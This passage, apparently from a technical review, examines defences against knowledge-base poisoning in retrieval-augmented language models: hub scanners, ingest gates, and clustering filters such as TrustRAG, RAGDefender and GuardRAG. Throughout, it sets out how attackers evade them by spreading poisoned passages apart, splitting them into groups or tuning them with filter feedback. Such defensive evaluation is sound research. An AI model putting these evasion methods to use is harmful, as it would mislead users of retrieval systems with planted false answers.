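Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for hubs in a stored collection. It combines four main tests:

- **Retrieval frequency.** The scanner counts how often each item comes up, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how far each count is above the median, in units based on the median absolute deviation.
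- **Spread across topics.** It groups the sample questions with K-means and checks whether an item's hits come from many groups or few.
- **Stability.** It adds small random changes to the questions' embeddings and checks whether the 200 most suspicious items still come up.
- **Duplicates.** It looks for identical and nearly identical items, which an attacker might plant to cover more questions, and adjusts their scores. It gives less weight to large groups of copies, since these are often harmless templates.

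The spread score is an entropy. If pⱼ is the share of an item's hits that come from question group j, and there are C groups:

spread = −(sum of pⱼ × log pⱼ) / log C

With four groups, an item with 25 hits from each group scores 1, and an item with 97 hits from one group and one from each of the others scores 0.12. In the experiments, hubs built to attract all kinds of questions scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06. The share of general hubs detected rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when this test was added to the frequency count.

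The evidence for the stability test may conflict with the scanner's published formula, which treats stable items as more suspicious. Habler and colleagues report that hubs made by averaging document embeddings are fragile, with hit counts that change by up to 68%, and conclude that the stability test catches them. But if those counts fall, the formula gives fragile hubs a lower suspicion score.

### From recall to workload

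The scanner ranks all items by their combined score, and the operator reviews a fixed share of them, called the alert budget. The first two rows show the results for the two image collections.

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Alerts | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 or MS-COCO (images) | About 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Food-101 or MS-COCO (images) | About 5,000 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 (100%) |
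| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 (100%) |

These are good results for small collections, but the same percentages are less practical for large ones. In a collection of a million passages, a 0.2% budget means 2,000 alerts. If ten of the passages were hubs, at least 1,990 of those alerts would be false. Reviewing all 2,000 at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, and a 0.4% budget would double that. The researchers also optimised the planted hubs directly as vectors, without having to find text that produces them.

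Habler and colleagues also scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, and the 99.9th was 5.0. Planted hubs in their other tests had scored 13 to 17, which they describe as a 5.8-fold separation from the 99th percentile. The separation from the 99.9th was 2.7-fold. None of the clean passages scored above 10, so they suggest investigating any passage that scores higher.

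This comparison is weak because the hubs were in different collections, about 200 times smaller. The scanner's 10,000 sample questions return 20 results each, or 200,000 in total. That averages 40 per item in a collection of 5,000 but only 0.2 per passage in a collection of a million. If the large scan used the same sample size, at least 80% of the passages were never retrieved, so the median count and the median absolute deviation were both zero. The frequency formula would then divide by zero unless the software substituted another value. A score of 13 may therefore mean something different in the small collections than in the large one. A fair test would plant hubs among the million passages.

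### The sample questions decide what is visible

A hub can also target one topic. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for clusters of similar captions. The hubs ranked first for every targeted caption but for only 8.6% of captions overall. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word ranked first for fewer of the targeted captions (29%), but also for fewer captions overall (0.2%).

Habler and colleagues planted ten topic-specific hubs alongside 15 harmless general hubs. When limited to ten alerts, the scanner found none of the planted hubs because all ten alerts went to harmless ones. It found all ten planted hubs when the scan used only questions on the targeted topic. An operator who doesn't know the targeted topic would have to repeat the scan for every topic, and 100 topics with ten alerts each would produce 1,000 alerts.

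Counting how often each passage is retrieved can miss even a broad attack if the sample queries are poorly chosen. Li and colleagues tested a filter that uses a sample of stored passages in place of questions and deletes any vector with more than twice the median number of hits, ignoring vectors with none. On HotpotQA, the filter cut the planted vectors' share of top-ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had used the centres of passage clusters. When the attacker used the centres of clusters of public questions, the share fell only from 93% to 92%. Questions and passages often occupy different regions of the embedding space, so the sampled passages rarely retrieved the second set of planted vectors. Habler and colleagues' main tests also used stored items and cluster centres as sample questions, so their scanner may miss the same kind of attack unless operators add real questions.

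### Checking passages before they enter

If scans are periodic, a hub added between them stays in place until the next one. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead check each document when it arrives. Their gate stores a set of sample questions and the similarity score of the tenth-ranked passage for each. It calculates the share of these questions for which the new document would enter the top ten, and holds the document for review if that share is too high.

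The limit was set to flag 1% of ordinary documents, which came to about four of the 5,571 sample questions. It caught every general hub planted as a vector and 91% of topic-specific hubs written as real, though unreadable, text. Glossary-style and overview passages were no more likely to be flagged than random ones, at about 1%.

However, the gate flagged 86% of natural hubs in one collection and 94% in another. Pathak and Sharma define natural hubs as the 1% of documents retrieved most often. The false-positive rate understates the harm, because most of the legitimate documents that the gate flags are the ones retrieved most often for users' questions. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count cannot separate natural hubs from planted ones and that someone has to check where the documents came from.

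### When a group of quiet passages does a hub's work

Pathak and Sharma (2026) attack their own gate in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. The attacker plants ten passages around one target question. Each is retrieved for too few sample questions to be flagged, but together they fill the top ten results for the target question. In a test with fluent text, each passage combined the question's wording with a made-up code presented as the correct answer. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated the code for 88% of the targets.

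An obvious defense is to examine documents that arrive together. A check for unusually similar documents caught every tight group, but the attacker could spread the passages out and still have them retrieved. A second check flagged documents retrieved for the same sample questions. Even with both checks, undetected poisoned passages took an average of 4.5 of the ten retrieval places. Allowing false alarms on up to 10% of honest uploads did not reduce that number.

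Pathak and Sharma argue that no check at this stage can solve the problem, because a planted group and an honest batch on a new topic look alike. Both are sets of similar documents in a region that few sample questions cover. Their proof extends the labelling argument for a single retrieved set to whole distributions of uploads. For any test that sees only the batch's embeddings and the sample questions:

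detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

A test's detection rate is the share of attack batches it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest batches it flags. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of attack and honest batches, which is the most that the probability of any event can differ between them. If TV were 0.05, a test that flagged 1% of honest batches could catch at most 6% of attack batches.

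The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show that TV is small. To estimate TV, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using every geometric measure they had. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from real batches already in the collection (AUC 1.00), but did no better than chance against honest batches in the same kind of location as the attacks (AUC 0.46). With the threshold set for 1% false positives on a mixed stream of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the location-matched honest batches.

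A better classifier might find a difference where this one found none. Pathak and Sharma also built the matched batches themselves, by moving the embeddings of real batches to locations that suited an attack, and did not measure how often honest uploads land there. A company documenting its first product in a new field might well produce such a batch, while a collection that grows mostly within familiar topics might rarely receive one. The paper is therefore strong evidence that this confusion is possible, but not that it will affect every collection.

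Pathak and Sharma still recommend the gate against single, broad hubs, and they propose adding a monitor that checks the results of real questions after documents are added. It flags a recently added group of documents that fills one question's results but rarely appears for others. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, it caught every attack with 1% false positives.

Unlike hub detection, this monitor treats a passage as suspicious when it is retrieved for too few questions. The honest uploads in its test were retrieved for many questions, so it is unclear how the monitor would treat a genuine document that only one person ever asks about. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that attackers could wait until their passages no longer count as recent, target a popular question, or submit their own questions to make the passages look in demand.

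### Distance from the centre and pairs retrieved together

*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested other geometric signs on an attack that plants two documents. One links an ordinary subject to the attacker's, and the other contains the harmful instructions. For the attack to work, the retriever must return both documents for the target question and neither for harmless ones.

One test flags documents far from the collection's centre, measuring distance as 1 minus the cosine between a document's embedding and the average embedding. This measure is cruder than Mahalanobis distance because it ignores how much the collection varies in each direction. Another test flags documents that are retrieved together unusually often. Thornton compared the two tests on Wikipedia articles and on posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. The table gives the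 best F1 for each test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Wikipedia | Security Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Retrieved together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Both geometric tests did badly even on Wikipedia. A test would score an F1 of 0.182 if it found every planted document but nine in ten of its alerts were false. On the security posts, an F1 of 0.003 would mean several hundred false alarms for each planted document, even if the test found them all. Thornton argues that the tests did worse there because text about bypassing logins stands out in an encyclopedia but is normal on a security site.

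A rule that flags documents far from the centre would also rate broad hubs as especially normal, because they work by being unusually central. Flagging central documents instead would miss Thornton's attack, whose documents lie far from the centre.

The third test in the table compares how often a document is retrieved for sensitive and harmless questions, so it uses retrieval behaviour and needs a list of sensitive questions. With false positives held to 0.01%, it found 67% of the planted documents on Wikipedia and 17% on the security site. Thornton calls these results exploratory, and the sample may have been tiny, since 67% and 17% match four and one out of six documents. The reported 6.8 to 9.7 alerts a day equals 0.01% of each collection's size, which is the number of false alarms from one full scan. The daily figure would depend on how often the operator runs the scan.

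## What happens when attackers vary their text to avoid clustering?

Attackers can make the poisoned passages for one question differ from one another so that they don't form a tight group. This tactic, called diversification, gets more poison past clustering filters. The TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG papers each test it on their own filter and report an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 23%. Attack papers from 2026 report rates of 24% to 48% for new attacks against TrustRAG, RAGDefender and SeCon-RAG.

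### What variation does to the geometry

The earlier worked example had three poisoned passages with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to one another. The four honest passages had a similarity of 0.60 to one another and 0.50 to the poisoned ones. The table shows which passages the published rules delete if only the similarity among the poisoned passages changes.

| Cosine among the poisoned passages | TrustRAG | RAGDefender | GuardRAG |
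|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | All three poisoned | All three poisoned | All three poisoned |
| 0.80 | Nothing | All three poisoned | Nothing |
| 0.55 | Nothing | Three honest | Nothing |

At a cosine similarity of 0.80, the poisoned passages are still much more alike than the honest ones, but TrustRAG and GuardRAG keep them because both filters use fixed limits. TrustRAG removes passages only if their average cosine similarity is above 0.85. In GuardRAG, the largest gap between nearest-neighbour distances now runs from 0.63 to 0.89. The midpoint of that gap, 0.76, is above the limit of 0.702, so the filter deletes nothing.

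RAGDefender has no fixed similarity limit. It deletes the passages that are most alike, so in this example varying the poisoned text has no effect until the poisoned passages are less alike than the honest ones. The filter then deletes honest passages instead.

Different wording can also help an attacker even if the embeddings stay close together, because TrustRAG keeps a group that fails its wording check.

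However, varying the text can weaken the attack. Passages whose embeddings are farther apart may also be farther from the question's embedding, so the retriever may leave them out. The passages must also agree on a false answer to reinforce it, which limits how much they can differ.

### Varied text without knowledge of the filter

The least informed attacker writes more varied text. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG with passages that differed in meaning, reasoning and style. With Mistral NeMo as the language model, the attack success rate was 1% to 9% on Natural Questions, 6% to 8% on MS MARCO and 7% to 18% on HotpotQA, depending on the number of planted passages.

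These figures are for both stages of TrustRAG together, so they don't measure how well clustering worked on its own. An appendix gives the share of poison in the retrieved set before and after clustering, and the ASR with the second stage alone. The table compares varied passages with ordinary ones when five passages are planted. The ordinary passages came from a single prompt and included the question. The detection rates are calculated from the two shares, assuming both are shares of the original five places.

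| Test set | Passages | Poison before clustering | Poison after | Detection rate | ASR, stage 2 only | ASR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Ordinary | 96% | 1% | 99% | 28% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Varied | 29% | 22% | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 100% | 27% | 4% |
| HotpotQA | Varied | 88% | 50% | 43% | 22% | 18% |
| MS MARCO | Ordinary | 89% | 2% | 98% | 22% | 7% |
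| MS MARCO | Varied | 20% | 17% | 16% | 10% | 7% |

Clustering missed most of the varied passages on all three test sets. Adding the clustering stage lowered ASR from 22% to 6% for ordinary passages, but only from 10% to 9% for varied ones, averaged over the test sets and over one to five planted passages. Most of the protection against varied text therefore came from the second stage, which uses the language model's own knowledge, and from the retriever failing to return many of the passages.

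HotpotQA gives the clearest evidence about clustering because the retriever returned 4.4 of the five varied passages per question, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 on the other two test sets.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers face a dilemma because only very similar passages can mislead the language model, and clustering catches those passages. The large drop in retrieval on Natural Questions and MS MARCO gives some support to such a trade-off. However, part of that drop probably comes from leaving out the copied question, which had already cut the share of poison from ordinary passages to 48% and 36%.

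The HotpotQA results are evidence against the claim that varied passages don't mislead the model. With only the second stage as a defence, varied passages succeeded for 22% of questions, compared with 27% for ordinary passages, even though fewer of the varied passages were retrieved. The paper doesn't report the attack success rate for varied passages in an undefended system, which would have tested the claim more directly.

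Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against rewritten poisoned passages, using MS MARCO and ten poisoned passages for every five clean ones. The attack success rate was 12% when the attacker substituted synonyms, 8% with paraphrases that changed the sentence structure, and 13% with a mixture of methods. Without rewriting, the rate at the same ratio was 4% to 10%, depending on the language model. They don't name the model they used in the rewriting tests, so rewriting may have raised the success rate by anywhere from zero to nine points.

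They also report that RobustRAG, which combines separate answers from each passage, had an attack success rate of 73% to 80% in these tests. But two thirds of the passages were poisoned, and a defence that relies on most answers coming from clean passages should fail there whether or not the attacker varies the text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well RobustRAG resists varied text.

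Paraphrasing is a mild test because encoders are trained to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so rewriting a passage may barely move its embedding. When Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on unpoisoned sets, paraphrases still formed tight groups, and GuardRAG deleted many of them. Cheng and colleagues tested their filter, RAGuard, on poisoned passages paraphrased by GPT-4 and, in a separate test, on poisoned passages rewritten by people. They concluded that RAGuard "remains highly effective", but neither test required the passages to be far apart in embedding space.

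### Attackers who know what the filter looks for

An attacker who knows that the filter looks for similar passages will try to make the poisoned ones less alike. When Kim and colleagues tested this, again with twice as many poisoned passages as honest ones, RAGDefender still lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 15%. That 15% is about twice the average at this ratio for poisoned passages that weren't varied.

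Kim and colleagues assume that the retriever returns every poisoned passage, so the attacker could spread the passages out without losing any places in the retrieved set. In that respect, the result is more reassuring. However, the paper doesn't report how similar the passages were after they were spread out. If their average cosine similarity fell only from 0.98 to 0.90, for example, the test would hardly have challenged a filter that ranks passages by relative similarity.

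The unpoisoned passages in this test also made the poisoned ones easier to filter, because on MS MARCO their average cosine with one another was only about 0.31. By the similarity floor derived earlier, ten poisoned passages that each have a cosine of 0.65 to the question must have an average cosine with one another of at least 0.36. Poisoned passages would be much harder to distinguish in a collection whose unpoisoned passages are very similar to one another.

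Kim and colleagues also tested several groups of poisoned passages, with each group supporting a different false answer. On Natural Questions, with 50 poisoned passages and five honest ones, the attack success rate was 18% with the defence and 99% without it.

The passages in these groups probably stayed close together despite their different answers, as the Macungie passages did. If they had formed two distant groups of 25, with the five honest passages closer to one of them, RAGDefender would have split the retrieved set into clusters of 25 and 30, because it always makes two clusters. The filter would then have deleted 25 or 30 passages, leaving at least 20 poisoned ones and an ASR much higher than 18%.

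Using several false answers also weakens the agreement between passages. This matters only if the attacker wants one particular answer rather than any wrong answer. Kim and colleagues don't explain which false answers they counted as successes.

Jiao and colleagues tried a similar split on GuardRAG. They divided five poisoned passages into a group of three and a group of two. The groups were meant to differ in meaning, but all five passages supported the same false answer. The split made almost no difference. The filter removed 99% of the poisoned passages, and ASR was 6%, the same as for the ordinary attack.

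The 99% removal rate suggests that the split didn't work, because GuardRAG deletes only one group per question. If the groups had been separate, the filter could have removed at most three of the five passages, or 60%. Assuming the retriever returned all five, an average of 99% means the groups were separate for at most 2.5% of questions. For nearly all the others, the filter must have merged the groups into one. The test shows that GuardRAG can remove poisoned passages when an attempt to diversify them fails, but it doesn't show what would happen if the groups were separate.

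### An attacker with feedback from the filter

GuardRAG did worse when the attacker could see how the filter responded. Jiao and colleagues let this attacker choose five passages from a pool of 15 to be spread out but still likely to be retrieved. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary attack and the split into two groups, all on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B.

| Attack | At least three poisoned passages retrieved | Detection rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
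|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 100% | 77% | 6% | 88% |
| Groups of three and two | 100% | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Feedback from the filter | 93% | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

At least in this test, the attacker could vary the passages enough to weaken the filter, and they were still retrieved and still supported the same false answer. At least three poisoned passages reached the top ten for 93% of questions, compared with 100% for the split, and the success rate without a defence was as high as before.

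The 93% may understate the loss, because a question counts in full whether the retriever returns three of the five passages or all of them. The average number retrieved would be more informative. But the unchanged ASR without a defence suggests that any further loss barely weakened the attack.

The filter may have missed whole sets of poisoned passages rather than one or two from each set. If it removed either all or none of the poisoned passages for each question, a detection rate of 72% would mean that it removed none for 28% of questions. If the attack succeeded on those questions at its undefended rate of 77%, the overall ASR would be 0.28 × 0.77 = 22%, close to the measured 23%.

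Accuracy fell by 24 points, while the attack success rate rose by only 17. At least 13% of replies contained neither the correct answer nor the attacker's, compared with at least 6% under the ordinary attack, possibly because GuardRAG deleted honest passages when the poisoned ones no longer formed the most suspicious group. Jiao and colleagues report no false-positive rate for this test, so this explanation can't be checked.

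This attacker knows a lot but only chooses five passages from 15. An attacker who kept rewriting passages in response to the filter could do better, so the 23% is closer to a minimum for a well-informed attacker than to a worst case.

### What attack papers from 2026 report

Researchers who design attacks have more incentive to find a filter's weaknesses than its developers do. The table shows results for two new attacks and for the original attack by Zou and colleagues in the same tests.

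| Filter | Test set | New attack | ASR, original attack | ASR, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | HotpotQA | *Divide and Doubt*, black-box | 2% | 29% |
| TrustRAG | HotpotQA | *Divide and Doubt*, white-box | 2% | 36% |
| SeCon-RAG | HotpotQA | *Divide and Doubt*, black-box | 2% | 26% |
| SeCon-RAG | HotpotQA | *Divide and Doubt*, white-box | 3% | 38% |
| RAGDefender | Natural Questions | InceptionRAG | 1% | 29% |
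| RAGDefender | HotpotQA | InceptionRAG | 13% | 24% |
| RAGDefender | MS MARCO | InceptionRAG | 7% | 42% |

*Divide and Doubt* (2026) tests an attack that spreads false information over varied passages. Its figures are averages over three language models, with five passages planted and five retrieved. The new attack did better than the original attack in all 12 comparisons involving the two clustering filters. In the most similar test by TrustRAG's developers, which used varied passages on HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 18%, but the two papers may count successes differently.

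The attack's advantage seems to come largely from evading clustering. Compared with the original attack, it raised ASR by 24 to 35 points against the two clustering filters, but by only 9 to 15 points against Astute-RAG, a defence that compares the passages with the language model's own knowledge. SeCon-RAG also has a language-model stage, so its figures, like those for TrustRAG, measure the whole system rather than clustering alone.

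The same paper reports gains of 58 to 60 points against a defence called RAGuard, which is probably the filter by Cheng and colleagues. If so, the filter's success against paraphrases poorly predicted how it would do against an attack designed to vary the passages.

*CamoDocs* describes another attack that leaves out the copied question and spreads the passages' embeddings apart. It succeeded against seven defences with three open models and two proprietary ones. Changing text to move its embedding can make it harder to read, and the attack includes a step to limit this damage. Unusual wording may therefore be another drawback of varying the passages, but an embedding filter would not measure it.

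*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the most different approach. It plants two passages, neither of which states the false answer, and the language model reaches that answer only by combining them. Planted passages usually have to agree on a false answer, but these do not, so their contents can be quite different.

In these tests, two of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned. Without a defence, InceptionRAG succeeded for 83% to 90% of questions, so RAGDefender prevented about half to three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. RAGDefender did much better against the original attack with the same number of passages, which suggests that the new attack's content helped it pass the filter. But two other attacks, which plant commands instead of false statements, also succeeded 14% to 25% of the time against RAGDefender, so the filter may just be weaker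 when only a few passages are poisoned. Kim and colleagues tested that case much less, as most of their tests had at least as many poisoned passages as honest ones.

TrustRAG also did poorly in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Their system uses a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's results before the language model reads them. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered the success rate of one new attack from 72% to 48%, and of a simpler version from 63% to 36%.

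These results are weaker evidence about diversification, because the passages came from a single prompt that did not ask for variety. In the stronger attack, an average of 4.2 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, so clustering should have had a group to find. Yang and colleagues do not report a separate figure for clustering, so the failure could have come from that stage, from the second stage with a small language model, or from how they set up TrustRAG.

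An attacker can also avoid forming a cluster by planting only one passage. With one passage and no filter, Yang and colleagues' stronger attack succeeded for 59% of Natural Questions queries.

### What a fair test would report

The developers' tests were mostly too weak to show how their filters would handle a determined attacker. Paraphrasing and splitting passages into groups are reasonable first checks, but the results don't show that either moved the embeddings far. Only GuardRAG's developers let the attacker use feedback from the filter, and that produced the highest attack success rate in the three teams' tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge leaving stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

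A fair test would optimise the passages against the quantity the filter measures, as Ben-Tov and Sharif did for vector length. It would then report how similar the passages were to each other under the filter's own encoder, a figure that none of the three teams reports. Without it, a low attack success rate could mean either that the filter handles varied passages well or that the passages were never very different.

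A test should report the detection rate for the filter alone, because the rest of a defence can keep the attack success rate (ASR) low even when the filter misses most poisoned passages. In Zhou and colleagues' results, TrustRAG kept ASR to 8% on Natural Questions with five varied passages, although clustering removed only about a quarter of those retrieved. A test should also report the average number of poisoned passages retrieved and the ASR without a defence, so that a failed attack doesn't count as a success for the filter.

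Loosening a filter's threshold usually catches more of the varied poisoned passages, but it also flags more honest ones, as Lee and Kim's measurements showed. A detection rate for varied attacks therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, preferably measured on data that includes clean sets in which several honest passages agree.

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG separately on poisoned passages chosen with feedback and on clean sets with added paraphrases. It removed 72% of the poisoned passages in the first test and 36% of the legitimate passages in the second, a difference of 36 percentage points. Against the ordinary attack on HotpotQA, it removed all the poisoned passages and 3% of the legitimate ones, a difference of 97 points.
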